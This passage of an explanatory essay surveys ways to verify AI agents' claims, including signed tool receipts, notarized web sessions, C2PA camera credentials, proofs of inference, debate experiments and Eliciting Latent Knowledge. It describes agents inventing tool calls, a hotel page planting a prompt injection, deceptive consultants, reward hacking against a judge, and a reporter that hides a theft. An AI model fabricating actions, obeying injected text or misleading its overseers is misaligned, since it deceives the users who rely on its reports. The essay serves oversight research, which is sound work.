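The larger weakness is that Basu planted the errors. To fake a tool call, Basu inserted a reference number that matched no receipt, which is what the checker looks for. A real model might write "I checked your archive folder too" and cite the genuine receipt for a search of the inbox. It might also cite a real result and overstate what it shows. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

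How often NabaOS's warnings are right also depends on how common errors are. If 5% of ordinary responses contained an error, and NabaOS caught 91% of those and raised false alarms on 4% of the rest, it would catch about 46 errors in 1,000 responses and raise 38 false alarms, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. An "Ungrounded" label is an even weaker sign of error, since 71.2% of the claims with that label were correct.

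### Keeping the key away from the agent

In NabaOS, the software that runs the agent also holds the key that signs receipts. If the agent can run code on the same machine, that code might be able to read the key and forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the key in a separate program that relays messages between the agent and its tools. The program signs receipts with public-key signatures, so a user can check a receipt without being able to forge one. Each log entry also includes a hash that depends on the entries before it, so a user can detect whether old entries have been changed or reordered.

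The program records whether a call succeeded, the tool tried it and reported a failure, the tool rejected it before starting, or the tool crashed during it. Only a successful call can support a sentence such as "I sent the email". In 40 test calls, ten for each outcome, the program recorded every outcome correctly. It also rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

Comparing receipts with sentences was much less reliable. In 60 further agent responses with real tool calls, the system caught 25 of the 26 that made unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 supported ones. About a third of its warnings were wrong, even though the receipts were sound.

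The separate program can sign only what passes through it. If the agent can also use a command line directly, its actions there leave no receipts. A tool can also be written to report success without doing anything, and the receipt will record that false report.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) moves the signature to the service that receives the call, such as the mail server in an email search. The service checks the agent's authorization, performs or refuses the action, and writes a receipt that only the agent's owner can decrypt. It then signs the receipt and submits it to a public log. The owner can search the log for every receipt linked to the agent's authorization, including those for actions the agent never mentioned. The company that runs the agent cannot forge these receipts without a service's key. But only services that have adopted the system can issue receipts, so a missing receipt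 proves little while adoption is incomplete.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Like receipts, PROV records actions. It is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing *provenance*, which means where something came from and what happened to it. PROV describes entities such as documents, activities such as searches, and the people or programs responsible for them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this is not enough for checking a research report, because a record of which pages an agent opened does not connect each claim to the passage it is based on.

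One of their examples is the AI Scientist, an automated research system that was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, and the system's report still claimed improved training efficiency. The logs recorded what had run but not why the system had treated higher accuracy as efficiency, and reviewers spent hours reconstructing the mistake.

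Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that connects sources, reasoning steps and claims, with links marked as supporting, contradicting, refining or being a prerequisite. They define four measures for it:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
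- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In the paper's worked example, an agent with four sources makes three claims. Only one claim has a complete path (coverage of 0.33), only one of four citations holds up (soundness of 0.25), and the report discloses none of the conflicts (transparency of 0). When a graph makes the reasoning from the same sources explicit, the report scores 1 on all three measures. The example is not an experiment, so it does not show that agents can build such graphs reliably.

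An agent that draws its own graph could also add the links after it has written the claims, as models do when they post-rationalize citations. Signing the graph would preserve those links but wouldn't make them accurate. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a later design that connects claims, evidence and actions, therefore reports separately whether the record is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim.

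### Why a secure web connection convinces only the people using it

Web browsers protect connections with a protocol called TLS. The browser and the website agree on secret keys for the session and use them to encrypt the data and detect changes. A customer who looks up a bank balance this way has good reason to think the number came from the bank.

The customer cannot use the session to convince anyone else, because both sides have the same keys. After the session, the customer could write a false balance and compute a valid authentication code for it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* compares a record of such a session to a screenshot. When a company's AI assistant opens a web page, the company is in the customer's position. It may know that the page is genuine, but its record of the page cannot prove this to the user, who still has to trust the company.

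TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that adds a witness, called a *verifier*, to the session. In its main mode, the client (here, the assistant's company) and the verifier each hold part of the session keys and must compute with them jointly. This prevents the client from forging the website's reply without letting the verifier read it. The verifier must take part during the session because the client could change the record afterwards.

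The client can later reveal part of the reply, such as a balance without the account number, and prove that this part matches what the website sent in the session. It does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

A user who runs the verifier does not have to trust a third party. Most users are not online during the session, so a *notary* runs the verifier for them and signs a statement that anyone can check later. The remaining risk is that the notary and the client collude to invent a session. A zero-knowledge proof cannot rule this out, because it shows only that the revealed data matches the session the notary vouched for.

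Requiring several notaries reduces the risk. Suppose each of three notaries has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, and the user accepts a session if at least two vouch for it. The chance that two or more are dishonest is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If one company controls all three, the chance is still 5%.

Joint computation uses a lot of data. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that a 1 KB request with a 100 KB reply would require the client to upload about 39 MB, of which 25 MB is a fixed amount per session. The protocol also supports only TLS 1.2, an older version. For public pages, where there is nothing to hide from the verifier, the client can use less data by routing the connection through the verifier.

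A notarized session shows what the website sent on one occasion. A company could still run five searches and give the user only the most flattering result.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

A camera can sign an image before it reaches any AI system. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard defines a signed record, called a *Content Credential* or manifest, that is attached to a file. According to C2PA (2025), the record contains assertions about the file's history, such as that a camera created it, and a hash that ties the record to the file. Software called a validator checks whether the signature is valid and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trusted list. C2PA also states that the credentials do not show whether the recorded history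 is true.

Google Messages on Android can now display an image's credentials (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*), but it does not tell users whether the image is real or fake. Many social media platforms remove or damage credentials when they resize an image, so a missing credential is poor evidence of forgery.

In August 2025, Nikon added the standard to its Z6 III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken, and he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. He got around the cryptography without breaking it, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, so the signature was genuine even though the history it certified was false.

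Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The forged pictures should then have failed every check, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the available validators did not look for revoked certificates by default. More than six months after the revocation, one validator still accepted the signature on a forged image and another rejected it, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

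That comparison comes from Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first study to analyse C2PA's core protocols with formal methods, which use mathematical models to look for ways an attacker could defeat a protocol. They identified two security goals that C2PA claims. Validators should detect changes to the credentials, and they should detect changes to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added three goals that they consider essential:

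- The camera and the validator should agree on the time of signing.
- Different validators should reach the same verdict.
- Validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

The C2PA standard and the products that follow it met none of the five. Checking for revoked certificates is optional, which alone defeats all five, because an attacker with a compromised key can sign anything. Attackers can also replace the trusted timestamp without detection, since nothing in the signed data refers to it. The standard lets a camera leave some parts of a file unprotected, and the researchers changed the location on a Pixel 10 Pro photograph without the validator detecting it. C2PA's certification programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine the code.

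Genuine images can fail verification too. A picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures.

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard (January 2026) adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. C2PA presented version 2.3 mainly as an expansion, with support for live video, more file types and a clearer editing history. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

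Later attacks show that serious problems remain. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that an attacker with full control of a Pixel phone could get its secure hardware to sign an AI-generated image, even though the key never left the hardware. In October, Buchanan used the unprotected parts of a file to make a picture seem older than it was (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). A valid credential is therefore some evidence of where a picture came from, but it is weak evidence when someone has a strong motive to forge one.

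An AI system that watches through a phone's camera may never receive a signed file. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes software that presents stored pictures and videos as a live camera feed during identity checks. Given such a feed, the AI may accurately describe an image that did not come from the camera.

### Proving which model produced the answer

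A provider can also prove how it produced an answer. A trusted hardware chip can sign a statement about the program it is running, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and the security of its design. A zero-knowledge proof of computation removes the need for that trust by showing mathematically that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt.

Basu argued that such proofs were too slow for a personal assistant because they took minutes per request. They have since become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a response from a model with 32 billion parameters, with 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking this one takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core. Sable does not keep the model's weights secret, so it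 suits models whose weights are already public.

Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result but changes some of the model's predictions. On a standard set of texts, the whole-number version's top choice for the next word or word fragment matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so the provider has to use that version to answer the user.

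Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one processor for a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the answer, and an answer that someone has cut short passes as complete. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that also hides the weights and skips the parts of a model that a request did not use.

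Basu's other objection still holds. If the prompt contains a search result with three emails and the model writes "five", a proof will confirm only that the model wrote "five". A description of an image that never arrived would also pass. The proof can help with occurrence, because a user who can read the full prompt can see whether it contained a search result, but it doesn't show whether that result came from the mail server.

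### Comparing guarantees and costs

| Method | What it can establish | Whom the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the agent's software | The software recorded this call and this result | Whoever controls the software and its key | Under 15 milliseconds per response in NabaOS |
| Receipt signed by the service | The service recorded this request and what it did | The service | Each service has to adopt the system |
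| Notarized web session | This website sent this data | The notary, unless the user ran the verifier | About 39 MB of upload for a small page |
| Signed camera image | A device with this key signed this file | The device's maker and the validator | Suitable devices and upkeep of certificates |
| Trusted hardware | A chip ran this program | The chip's maker | Suitable chips |
| Proof of model computation | This model produced this text from this prompt | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 41–50 times the model's running time in Sable |

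The right method depends on whom the user doubts. Someone who runs an assistant on their own computer controls the key, so simple receipts are enough to catch a model that invents searches. In a dispute with the company that runs the assistant, the company's own receipts are weak evidence because it could have made them up. A receipt from the mail server or a notarized session would be much stronger.

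Combining methods can still leave gaps. A notarized session covers the path from the mail server to the company, and a proof of computation covers the path from the prompt to the answer. The formatter runs between those two paths, so neither method would detect it leaving out most of the results. Trusted hardware could show that the company had run a particular formatter, but someone would still have to read its code.

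### Authentic sources that mislead

Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel because its website promises quiet rooms. A notarized session can show that the hotel's server sent that promise, so the assistant did not invent it. It can't show whether the promise is honest, and there may, for example, be a building site next door.

The most that such proof can achieve is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a quotation really comes from the website named, that the site is right 80% of the time, and that an invented quotation would be right half the time. The chance that the quoted claim is true is:

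0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

Proof of origin raises the chance that the claim is true to 0.80, the site's own reliability. If only half of such quotations were genuine, it would raise the chance from 0.65 to 0.80. Proof of origin helps most when fabricated quotations are common, but it cannot make a claim more reliable than its source.

Pictures have the same limit. Someone could point a signing camera at actors staging a robbery, and the image would be unedited, with the correct time and place. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that checking the signature can show that the signed record has not changed, but not that the scene is true. A legitimate signer can also create a misleading record without staging a scene, by attaching a false description to a picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a valid signature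 would only attribute that description to a key.

A genuine page can also contain text meant for the assistant instead of the reader. The hotel might add a line in tiny print telling AI systems to leave out complaints about noise. An assistant that mistook this for a user instruction would obey it, a problem known as prompt injection. The receipt for the page would be valid, and its hash would cover the planted line. If the runtime had also saved the page, an investigator could later find the line and prove that the hotel's server had sent it, but the user would already have booked the room.

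## Checking a report without seeing the evidence

Proof of origin can tie a description to a specific camera, but someone who cannot see the scene still has to decide whether the description is right. Blind people face this problem whenever they use an app such as Be My AI or Seeing AI to identify a bottle, read a letter or choose clothes. They have developed ways to check descriptions without sight, and many of these would also help sighted users who cannot see the evidence.

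### How blind people check descriptions

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 blind people who often use such apps. The participants tried the apps on familiar things, where a mistake would do little harm. They also checked results by using their other senses, comparing several apps or devices, and sometimes asking a sighted person.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these methods, based on interviews with six people. One participant scans the barcode on a can of beans, then checks whether the AI also identifies it as beans. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the app if it answers "bottle" three times. A third calls a human volunteer about documents or money if the AI is behaving oddly.

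Scanning the barcode is probably the best of these checks because a scanner looks up a number instead of interpreting a picture, so it fails for different reasons than an image model does. Taking several photographs protects against glare or a bad angle, but the same model interprets all of them and may mistake a cleaning product for shampoo every time. Touch can confirm the shape of a medicine bottle but not the dose printed on it.

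Participants in the same study also liked to question the app. One asked whether a shirt was really red, and the app replied that it was maroon. The app may have been correcting a mistake, but a model that changes its answer whenever someone doubts it would also change correct answers. Asking "What colour is this shirt?" in a new conversation would be a fairer test, although the answer would still come from the same model.

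Checking takes time. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The median conversation had three turns and the longest had 21, partly because people needed several attempts to take a usable photograph. Users therefore save their effort for claims where a mistake would matter. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study double-checks medicine but does not care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi.

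For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 people, who preferred a person's help with financial, medical and navigation tasks. One caught a measurement error through prior knowledge of the subject, not because the tool expressed any doubt. Dey and colleagues point out that users have the least to check a description against when they most need it. A user also has to recognise in advance that a mistake would be serious, which is difficult if the description is their only source of information about the situation.

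Users can also misjudge how often an app is right. Sakib and colleagues found that people often blamed a wrong description on their own photography, such as poor lighting or standing too close. Someone who does this will overestimate how accurate the app is with a good photograph.

Some of these methods do not work for agents that carry out long tasks. Sakib and colleagues note that a user cannot take three photographs of a scheduling decision. Calling a volunteer is also little use after the agent has sent the message or confirmed the purchase.

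### Comparing nine descriptions of one image

Comparing several apps by hand is slow, so *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a program that automates the comparison. The program prompts three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to describe an image three times each. Another model splits the nine descriptions into single facts and combines them into one text that includes the differences, such as "a marble or glass or wood top". It also writes a short summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only one mentions.

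Fifteen blind people tested the program on nine images. Each participant received a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined text and summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that might be false, speculative or just opinion.

| What participants received | Claims flagged | False or speculative claims correctly flagged | False alarms | Average reliability rating (out of 7) |
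|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 24 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 101 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined text and summary | 118 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The remaining flags were for opinions or were irrelevant. With the combined text and summary, participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims as with one description. This figure includes false alarms, but correct flags rose about as much, from 18 to 91. False alarms fell from about one in five to one in eight of the flags for false or speculative claims.

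People's ability to find errors may have improved less than these figures suggest. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, so they probably also contain more errors. Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors the participants missed. They also chose difficult images, such as blurred photographs and complicated charts, on which models were likely to disagree. The lower reliability ratings were reasonable for these images, but the study did not test whether people would also become too suspicious of good descriptions.

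When participants had the combined text and summary, they flagged 118 claims, 112 of them because the models disagreed. With only one description, they mostly complained about missing detail or noticed tentative wording. One participant trusted the description of a bar chart because it sounded factual, although it was among those with the most errors. Disagreement is a better clue than tone, but it can also lead people to doubt a true claim. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

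Agreement among models cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Every model may misread a blurred "6 mg" as "8 mg", and they may all fail to mention a warning label. If the photograph never arrived, models that predict the same kind of picture may also invent similar descriptions.

### Why a second opinion has to be independent

Agreement adds little when the sources share their mistakes, as with Goldman's guru and his followers. In the earlier hazard example, the system was right 90% of the time whether or not a hazard was present, so one warning had a likelihood ratio of 9 and raised the probability of a hazard from 0.1 to 0.5. A warning from a second, equally accurate system would raise it to 0.9 if the two systems' errors were independent, but would leave it at 0.5 if the second system always repeated the first.

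Now suppose that a second system is equally accurate and gives the same warning. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the odds are:

(1/9) × 9 × 9 = 9

The probability of a hazard is then 0.9, because in 1,000 cases the second system confirms 81 of the first system's 90 true warnings and only nine of its 90 false ones.

If the second system merely copies the first, it confirms all 180 warnings and the probability stays at 0.5. Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. If the second system copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of:

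(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7

This raises the probability of a hazard only from 0.5 to about 0.63, although someone who saw two matching warnings might expect much more.

Counting descriptions can lead to the same mistake. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the program reports a table top as marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%), which are shares of nine descriptions, not probabilities. All three GPT descriptions and two of Gemini's gave marble, while all three of Claude's gave glass. Repeated answers from the same model are likely to share its errors, so the evidence is closer to two models against one than to five independent descriptions against three.

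Adding more copies of the same model to a panel of AI judges can do little to improve its accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve the accuracy of panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

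### Auditing a random sample

A user who cannot check every report may still be able to have some of them checked. For example, a blind person could save an app's descriptions with the photographs and ask a sighted friend to look at a random selection. If 5% of the descriptions are false, the chance that 59 random checks find none of them is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If all 59 descriptions are correct, the user has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the friend would have to check 299 descriptions. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

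The descriptions to check have to be chosen at random, because many false ones sound convincing and checking only the suspicious ones would miss them. Checking only familiar objects could make the app seem more accurate than it is, since those may be easier to recognise. The app also must not be able to predict which descriptions someone will check, or it could be accurate only on those.

A clean audit is weak evidence that there are no rare errors. If one description in 500 dangerously misidentifies a medicine, 59 random checks have an 89% chance of missing every such case. Someone taking medicine would do better to have each label checked.

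Random checks can also test parts of a single claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model claiming that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as that no speaker has two talks at once, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check finds one with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the model defends the schedule.

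If only one of 20 requirements has a conflict, checking one requirement has a 5% chance of finding it, and checking ten has a 50% chance. Sampling saves little work here, because the organiser would have to check 19 of the 20 to reduce the chance of missing the conflict to 5%.

Some mathematical claims allow a much better test. To check that a table of numbers C is the product of tables A and B, a user can multiply both C and AB by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If C is wrong anywhere, each test has at least a 50% chance of revealing it, so the chance that five tests all miss the error is at most about 3%. Errors in ordinary-language reports are seldom this easy to detect, because a false sentence about one email leaves the sentences about the others unchanged.

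Reviewers can make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues show that extra checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one. A reviewer who wrongly finds fault with 2% of correct descriptions has about a 70% chance of making at least one false accusation when checking 59 correct descriptions. Rechecking each apparent error would remove many of these false accusations.

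### Debate about a text the judge cannot read

An audit requires someone to look at the evidence, but the judge in a debate sees only the parts that the debaters choose to quote. Experiments that hide the text from the judge usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. The comparison helps measure how much a user can learn by questioning one source. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a harsher test than questioning an assistant that is usually right.

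In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. They had read a science fiction story, and the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were exact. The judge could comment or ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate.

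Debate judges saw about 3.5% of the story on average and chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get important evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence, which can expose omissions the judge would not know to ask about.

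*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo and tested human and AI judges. The table compares the accuracy of judges who could not read the story.

| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges (2023) | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
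| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, AI judges (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 debaters quoted much less new material than human debaters and often repeated themselves, which may explain why debate between them did not help. In the 2024 study, selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. This matters because developers often train models on people's approval, which can reward persuasive answers.

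Human judges in the 2024 study were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. In consultancy, judges again erred most often because they could not get a dishonest expert to reveal the decisive passage. If no such passage appeared, they could not tell whether the expert was hiding it or it did not exist.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, with AI models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. On tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but not having the judge read the article. On tasks where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

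Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use of an assistant. The judges then accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers in debates where one side chose its answer.

### Verified quotations and argument

The success of debate about hidden texts may come from the arguments, the quotations checked by software, or both. The 2024 study with GPT-4 Turbo tested this by letting the experts use only quotations, only arguments, or both. A program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched the story's text.

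In both debate and consultancy, AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judges less accurate because any free text helped the expert defending the wrong answer. Much of the judges' accuracy therefore came from the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also suggests that some of the gains in earlier experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

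But verified quotations do not fully explain how accurate judges are in debates. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, but their judges were less accurate. Having an opponent changes which passages the judge sees and gives the judge some reason to believe a claim that the opponent has not refuted.

The software can show only that certain words appear in the text. A debater can still quote a character who is lying, or leave out the sentence that changes the meaning. In about a quarter of the debates that ended in the wrong answer in the 2024 study, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. AI judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to trust them. According to the study, a debater could invent a different story that supports the wrong answer if there were no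 verification.

This makes the method easier to apply to an assistant's report about emails than to a description of a photograph. Software can check whether a quoted sentence is in Alice's message. The closest thing to a quote from a photograph is a cropped section, which does not help someone who cannot see that either.

A judge in these debates gains partial access to the evidence, which is a problem when the evidence must stay secret, for example because it contains medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about a single AI system to debate. In its formal model, adding an honest opponent with limited computing power does not make it possible to convince the judge while keeping the evidence hidden from both the opponent and the judge.

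### Debate without a hidden text

Recent experiments have tested debate in which the debaters have no hidden text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure scientific and technological topics. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but stayed roughly the same after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so the difference in final accuracy was only about nine percentage points.

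These results suggest that argument can help people even without machine-verified quotations. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. The questions and the judges' initial beliefs differed from those in the hidden-text experiments, so the gap between this figure and 84% or 88% does not measure the value of quotations.

Debate helped some AI judges and not others. When the judges had no assigned starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

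Elasky and colleagues suggest why debate helps some judges and not others, based on five pairs of models. In their version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. Debate helped the judge in three pairs, mainly by making it accept fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critic responded. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

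A judge who cannot see the evidence cannot check a critic's objections against it. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, a judge who has the program can test it, but a blind user cannot check a critic's claim that there is no dog in a photograph. The objection can still give the user a reason to ask someone who can see.

### A reporter that matches what the user would believe

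*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a case in which none of a user's checks would work. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and places a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal model may represent the theft, but the user sees an ordinary image of a diamond.

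To find out what the system represents, the owner trains a *reporter*, a component that answers questions using the system's internal state. The owner can supply correct training answers only for cases that people can judge, such as when the camera is working normally. Two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* answers according to whether the internal model represents the diamond as present. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts the owner would conclude from the camera image.

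The two reporters agree whenever the owner would be right. When the screen hides a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the camera shows a diamond, the human simulator gives the same report whether or not the diamond has been stolen. That report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to what the owner can already see.

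The owner cannot discover this by asking more questions, because the reporter will give whatever answers the owner would find plausible. A second human simulator would agree with the first, and an audit that relied on the camera would find no errors. A debate would help only if an opponent could point to evidence of the theft that the owner could check.

One proposal is to favour reporters that are simple or use little computation, since simulating a person's reasoning should take a lot of work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that translating the system's knowledge into human terms might take even more if the system represents the world very differently from people. Another proposal is to get the training answers from better-informed people, such as experts with AI assistants. This would reduce errors, but the reporter might still simulate those experts and be wrong whenever they would be.

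These objections describe possible results of training, which may not be typical. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so a method they reject could still work for many real systems.

Training can move a model towards answers that its evaluator accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Unlike a user who cannot see the evidence, the judge could read the whole problem, so its errors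 came from limited ability.

Another approach is to read the model's internal state without relying on a reporter's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could usually still recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the classifiers against known answers, which the vault's owner doesn't have for thefts that nobody has noticed.

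The owner could also get evidence without relying on the camera, such as by putting a scale under the diamond or sending someone into the vault. A thief would then also have to keep the scale's reading unchanged, and a human simulator would give a false report only when all the available evidence was misleading. The worst case therefore arises only when nobody can get better evidence, but someone can usually open the mailbox and count Alice's emails.

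## How people weigh reports they do not or cannot check

Most people who could check an AI system's count of Alice's emails never do. They decide how much to believe the system from what they can see, such as the wording of the answer, a few links or a label giving the system's confidence. Even people with no deadline often do this. Research on these decisions measures several things that are easy to confuse.

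### Trust, reliance and correct reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or following advice. Someone can distrust an assistant and still use its answer because looking further is too much work.

*Correct reliance* means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. It depends on two probabilities:

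P(user accepts given right answer) and P(user accepts given wrong answer)

A user over-relies on an AI if they often accept its wrong answers, and under-relies if they often reject its correct ones. Anything that makes people more willing to accept every answer reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a study of 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could also search the web or ask other chatbots. Those whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all six questions, trust had no detectable relation to accuracy.

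Half the participants used a chatbot that gave the same answers in a friendlier tone, with emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often. The effect on right answers was nearly as large but not statistically significant, so the tone probably made people more likely to agree in general.

### How citations affect trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant received answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants who received citations got the top Google results for the answer, and others got links from earlier participants' questions.

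Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was small enough to be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and random ones scored about 0.27 points below relevant ones, which puts random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations. The number and spread of the ratings imply a standard error of about 0.1, so this gap could be due to chance. The only direct comparison was between answers without citations and answers whose random citations participants had checked. The checked answers averaged 7.55, which was slightly but not significantly lower. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more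 certain than they are.

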